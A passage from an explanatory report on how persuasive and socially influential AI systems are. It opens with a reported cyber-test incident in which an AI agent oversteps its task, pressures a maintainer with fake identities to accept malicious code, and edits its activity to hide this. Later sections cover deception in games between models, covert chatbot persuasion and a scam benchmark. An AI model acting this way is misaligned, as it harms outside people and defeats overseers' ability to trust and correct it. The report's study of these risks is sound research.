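Social behaviour can also appear in tests of other abilities. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability by asking agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It left internet access on and switched off some of the developers' safeguards to measure the models' full ability. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people or organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)).

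In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

A cyber score alone would have shown only whether the agent found the data. Suppose one agent gives up, another tries permitted methods until time runs out, and a third spends hours impersonating people without success. All three score 0. If the impersonator had found the data, it would have scored 1, the same as an agent that found it while following the rules. AISI discovered the behaviour when staff reviewed the runs after its security monitoring flagged unusual network traffic. Evaluators could also record whether an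 agent contacted anyone, who it claimed to be and what it asked for.

The incident is evidence of what a model may try, but not of skill, since the maintainer wasn't persuaded. It also happened under unusual conditions. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution, though agents also overstepped in some runs without that problem.

Asking the model about its intentions would not have been a reliable check. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that in simulated repeats of the test, Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

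### From games between models to people

Most recent rankings come from games between models, and nobody seems to have compared them with rankings of the same models in games with people. Some winning tactics clearly wouldn't transfer to people. In one of Duffy and colleagues' experiments, a model playing Turkey tried to win over hostile powers, all played by a small Mistral model. A command from a fake administrator worked about as often as the best honest or dishonest argument and improved relations more than twice as much. Lies and apologies also worked better than reasoning, whereas facts worked best on people in the large political trials.

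*Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) compares models with people in Mafia and concludes that models are better deceivers, because the guilty players were harder to identify from transcripts of the models' games. But the models had played only against each other, and human villagers might have asked better questions and exposed them.

Games that mix people and AI agents provide a little evidence. In *The Stackelberg Speaker* (2025), 16 volunteers each played five games of Werewolf with six AI agents. The researchers' agent, which had learned from games between models, won more often than the human players, who won 40 percent of their games. It also drew the fewest votes from people. This suggests that some skill transfers to games with people, but six of the volunteers had never played before. Each volunteer was also the only person at the table, so an agent could win mostly by fooling other models.

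Cicero's Diplomacy games with people are a more demanding test, and they show that a system can beat people while persuading them only half as often as other people do. But Cicero dates from 2022, and newer models have since been more persuasive than experts in one-to-one conversations. No one seems to have repeated the Diplomacy measurements with people and a current model. The games also lasted only about three hours, so they can't show whether a group of colleagues would keep trusting a model after it had broken a promise to one of them.

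## When laboratory tests overstate influence

In most persuasion trials, researchers pay people to discuss a topic the researchers chose. Outside a trial, people use chatbots for their own purposes and may rarely or never debate policy with them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on AI persuasion relies on "enforced exposure." An evaluator who treats a paid conversation as typical could greatly overrate a model's influence.

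### Eight weeks of quiet argument

The most direct evidence of this comes from a preregistered field experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026). The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot that argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, but then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

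| Kind of persuasion | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Equivalent shift on a two-option policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

One open conversation therefore had more than ten times the effect of eight weeks of stealth persuasion. If the standard deviation were 25 points on a 100-point scale, the effect would be about 9 points for the conversation and 0.9 points for the stealth persuasion. The 9-point effect is close to what the laboratory trials found, so these participants don't seem to have been unusually hard to persuade.

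The stealth effect may be zero. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and the margin of error would be roughly 0.09 standard deviations, or 0.05 with a good adjustment for earlier attitudes. But even with the wider margin, the top of the range is about 0.12, only a third of the effect of the open conversation.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This is a strong argument about ordinary users, but the result is less clear evidence about the chatbot's skill, because the average depends on how often the policy came up and how well the chatbot argued when it did. If stealth exchanges worked as well as open conversations and their effects didn't fade, an average of 0.034 would mean that only about 9 percent of users had one (0.034 / 0.36). In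 that case, the same chatbot might still sway someone who discusses politics with it every evening. But if most users discussed the policy several times, the chatbot was a poor persuader under these conditions.

### Why one conversation did more

In an open conversation, the AI has a person's attention on a single subject for several minutes, long enough to make dozens of factual claims. A chatbot that has to wait for the subject to come up, and then hide its purpose, may make only one or two.

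Laboratory trials make sure that participants pay attention to the AI. In one experiment from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), participants from a recruitment site talked to a chatbot about the minimum wage, immigration or transgender rights. They had to stay on the page for at least 30 seconds, and the software moved them on after 500 seconds. The researchers measured their attitudes immediately afterwards.

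Hiding an AI's persuasive purpose doesn't seem to help it much. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports an experiment on conspiracy beliefs in which belief fell by 9.1 points even when researchers told people that the AI would try to persuade them. That result differed from the standard version by about 1.8 points, which could easily be chance. The only change that clearly weakened the AI's effect was an instruction to argue without evidence or reasoned counterargument. A chatbot that hides its purpose may therefore gain little, and it may lose much of its influence if hiding the purpose means leaving out evidence.

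Trials on policy issues find large effects partly because people's views on those issues are weakly held. That can't explain the gap in Kalla's experiment, because random assignment should have made the groups' initial views similar.

Persuasion is harder outside the laboratory because people also hear from opponents. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT for three rounds about an economic misconception they held. Telling people that the chatbot was politically biased reduced its persuasive effect by 28 percent. Opponents of a real campaign would have good reason to make the same accusation.

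Timing probably explains some of the gap too. A stealth remark in the first week had seven weeks to fade, while laboratory trials usually measure attitudes within minutes. If 40 percent of the open conversation's effect remained after a month, roughly as in the *Science* trial, it would be 0.14 standard deviations, still four times the stealth effect. Fading alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

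### Getting people to reply

Some campaigns used AI chatbots to text voters before the US midterm elections of November 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, published on 30 October, reports that the chatbots use material the campaign has approved and can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House of Representatives in West Virginia, used the technology and described himself as "personally pretty against AI."

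Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites the CBS report for one campaign's results. Only 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted replied at all, and 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. If people who don't reply are unaffected, the average effect is:

**average effect on everyone texted = share who reply × average effect on those who reply**

Suppose a conversation moves people by 13 points, about as much as in the trials against experts. The average effect on everyone texted would then be 0.017 × 13, or about 0.2 points. If the people who stayed engaged for an hour moved that far and nobody else moved, the average would be between 0.02 and 0.04 points.

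Offering people money may not be enough to get them to discuss politics with an AI. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a feature in *Science*, describes Facebook advertisements in which Yale researchers offered people a dollar to do so. Of the 8,000 people the advertisements reached, 73 (0.9 percent) exchanged at least two rounds of messages with the AI.

These figures come from one campaign and one set of advertisements, and neither included a human persuader for comparison. A volunteer who texted the same voters might have got as few replies. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that some people in the political texting industry expect AI to transform campaigns, while others think political texts are a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve.

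Getting a stranger to reply is also a social skill, and the trials against experts didn't test it. A canvasser who can keep a stranger talking for two minutes may be more useful to a campaign than one who argues brilliantly once someone is listening. The laboratory trials could therefore have overstated AI's influence, because they left out one of the hardest parts of persuading people.

### What the midterms and influence campaigns can show

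Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in the world as it is in studies, its effects should be visible by now. By his account, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads for the midterms and admitted that the ads weren't very effective. Republicans spent about 90 percent of this money and lost heavily. Polls also underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. If AI ads had caused a late swing, Republicans should have beaten their polls instead.

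Advertising spending and polling errors are weak evidence about the persuasive ability that the trials measured. An AI-generated advertisement is usually a fixed message that can't answer a viewer's objections, so spending on it is a poor measure of how well a chatbot argues. Polls would already reflect any persuasion that happened before they were taken, so only later persuasion could appear as a polling error.

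Even a late effect would be hard to detect, because there was no second election without AI for comparison. If AI advertising had added 1 point to the Republican vote while other causes led the polls to underestimate Democrats by 5, the polling error would still have been 4 points, the same as if the advertising had done nothing and other causes had produced the whole error. The result makes a huge pro-Republican effect unlikely, but it can't rule out an effect of a point or less.

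A campaign could learn more by choosing at random which voters to text and then surveying both groups. But if survey responses have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting an average effect of 0.2 points would take about 88,000 people per group, even after adjusting well for their earlier attitudes. Most campaigns therefore couldn't tell whether texting was slightly useful or almost useless.

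Tadepalli's evidence from covert influence campaigns is somewhat better. OpenAI's first report on these campaigns covered five and rated each on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far a campaign spreads. None scored above 2. Tadepalli adds that many campaigns used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. A campaign can't persuade people without a real audience, so this supports the argument that getting attention is the main obstacle.

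But the scale measures spread, so an operation that privately persuaded a few important people would score low too. Clumsy operations may also be easier for OpenAI to find. The same problem affects Tadepalli's observation that the bots on social media don't seem to persuade anyone, because a convincing bot would look like a person.

Nobody has shown that AI has a large political effect outside studies, and several attempts to reach people have gone badly. This evidence is too limited to support Tadepalli's flat claim that AI's success in studies does not carry over to the world.

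### How persuasive the sceptics think AI is

The sceptics don't dismiss the experiments. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that AI can persuade people but calls this the easy part. Simon thinks getting someone's attention is harder, and shifting an established view harder still.

Simon supports this with an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues, who also ran the recruitment-site experiment described above. They put the cost of persuading one voter with AI at $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. A campaign with $1 million could therefore persuade between 13,000 and 21,000 voters with AI, and 10,000 without it. That advantage is worth having, but it is far smaller than the gap between a chatbot's running costs and a canvasser's wages.

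Forethought's Linch places AI's persuasive ability somewhere between that of the median person and the median professional, using a broad definition that covers winning arguments, mass persuasion, building relationships, seizing attention and even inventing new ideologies. Linch accepts that AI beats experts at narrow tasks, but calls the set-ups contrived and notes that the canvassers in the charity experiment were asking for fractions of a pound. Linch also thinks experiments may not bring out the models' full ability, partly because of the Zurich result, though different measures could explain that result.

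Linch bases the estimate more on an overall impression of AI's effects in the world than on the experiments, and that impression is hard for anyone else to check. AI's apparent lack of impact could mean that it is a mediocre persuader, that few people have used it well, or that most voters ignore texts from strangers.

Linch's estimate doesn't necessarily conflict with the trials, because a professional's success depends on more than conversation. A diplomat has an embassy and years of contacts, and a salesperson has customers who have already walked into the shop. An evaluator should count these advantages when predicting AI's influence on society, but remove them when comparing skill in conversation, as the trials largely did. A model could be better at conversation than most professionals and still have less influence than they do.

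There may also be a limit to how much anyone can persuade. According to Huxiu's summary, the Stanford sociologist Robb Willer thinks the best methods may already be closer to the ceiling than the floor because people have studied persuasion for so long. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan points out that earlier communication technologies raised similar fears, many of which proved exaggerated. Both arguments are reasons to be cautious about dramatic predictions, but neither shows how far current models are from the limit.

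### Why politics may be the wrong place to look

Political views are hard to change because people hear about politics from many sources and may share their views with friends and family. Someone who asks a chatbot how to handle a difficult manager is already listening to it and may have no other adviser. The quiz experiments showed that people may keep following an adviser that is always wrong if they never learn the right answers. A small effect on views about economic policy is therefore weak evidence of how many employees would follow bad advice about a contract.

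Once people are in a conversation, AI can also change what they do. Hackenburg and colleagues compared their petition-signing results with earlier experiments and found that the AI's effects were similar to, and often larger than, those of other methods, including canvassing and direct messages. They acknowledge that they paid for participants' attention, and suggest that getting people to engage may be the main obstacle. Users of some chatbots already engage, because they start the conversations themselves.

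Companionship is the clearest case. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a trial in which participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. At the start, they said whether they would choose an AI or a person to talk to about personal issues. The paper reports that AI emotional support shifted preferences even when people hadn't chosen it. Kalla's experiment lasted twice as long and barely moved political views, so the result of a long trial may depend on which outcome the researchers measure. However, the daily reminders in the emotional support trial also secured attention that an ordinary chatbot would have had to attract without them.

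Fraud doesn't require a large average effect either, because a few payments can make it worthwhile. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tested ten models as sellers running an advance-fee scam, in which the buyer pays for goods that never arrive. Each model had 30 conversations with each of four simulated buyers. Seven models got the most credulous buyer to pay in at least 90 percent of conversations. Kimi also got the most guarded buyer to pay in 63 percent. Grok never got any buyer to pay.

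These rates are a better measure of the models' willingness to scam than of the danger to real victims. Simulated buyers may give in far more easily than real ones, and some low scores came from models that didn't go through with the scam. One of them, Muse, warned the cautious buyer in 16 of 30 conversations. A fraudster would also have to find real buyers, though on a marketplace buyers often make contact first.

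An average success rate is least useful when an attacker needs to persuade only one person. Suppose an attacker approaches 100 employees who could each grant access to a company's network, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being persuaded. The chance that at least one gives in is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

People have already used AI to try to influence others. UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) cites reports of state-linked groups that built false identities with AI to get hired as IT workers in Western companies, and of extremist groups that used it to expand recruitment. The institute cautions that these examples don't show how effective the influence is.

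### Small effects on many people

A small average effect could still decide a close referendum if it reached enough people. If Kalla's estimate of 1 percentage point is right and applied to 10 million users of one chatbot, about 100,000 of them would change their answer on the policy.

This calculation assumes that an uncertain estimate is correct and that people vote as they answer surveys. It also applies only to someone who can change the chatbot itself. A campaign that sends texts can't do this, and its opponents can send texts too, so some of the effects would cancel out. A company that gave its chatbot a hidden political aim could push all 10 million people in the same direction, and its opponents might not know there was anything to counter. The main danger to democracies from a small effect may therefore be control of a popular chatbot rather than rival campaigns' use of AI.

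### Whether unnoticed influence can be ruled out

People often fail to notice that something has influenced them, so a lack of visible influence may be weak evidence that none occurred. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely people would be to notice a large effect. Suppose an observer starts with a 50 percent belief that AI has swayed many voters. If such influence would go unnoticed 90 percent of the time, seeing no sign of it should lower the belief only to 47 percent (0.9 / 1.9). If it would go unnoticed 20 percent of the time, the belief should fall to 17 percent (0.2 / 1.2).

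This argument becomes impossible to refute if its supporters treat every failure to find influence as proof that the influence is subtle. But researchers can measure an effect that participants don't notice by comparing the opinions of two randomly assigned groups. Kalla did this with a chatbot designed to hide its purpose. A large hidden effect would have appeared as a difference between the groups.

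The result is strong evidence against the claim that a chatbot like this one can quietly cause large shifts in ordinary users' views on an economic policy within eight weeks. It doesn't rule out that a better model could do so over two years, or on a subject that users raise every day. Those claims can still be tested if their proponents state in advance how large an effect they expect and how long it should take. Someone who predicted a shift of 0.3 standard deviations within eight weeks should accept that they were wrong about a case like Kalla's.

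Researchers can also check a chatbot's answers for slant that could influence users. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a study in which 160 Americans asked the same election questions in their own ChatGPT accounts just before the midterms, twice with the memory feature on and twice with it off. Two AI judges from different companies rated each answer's partisan slant from −3 to +3. If repeated audits found no slant, that would be evidence against hidden influence through such answers, unless the judges missed the slant because they shared it. Researchers who did find a slant would still need an experiment to tell whether it had changed anyone's mind.
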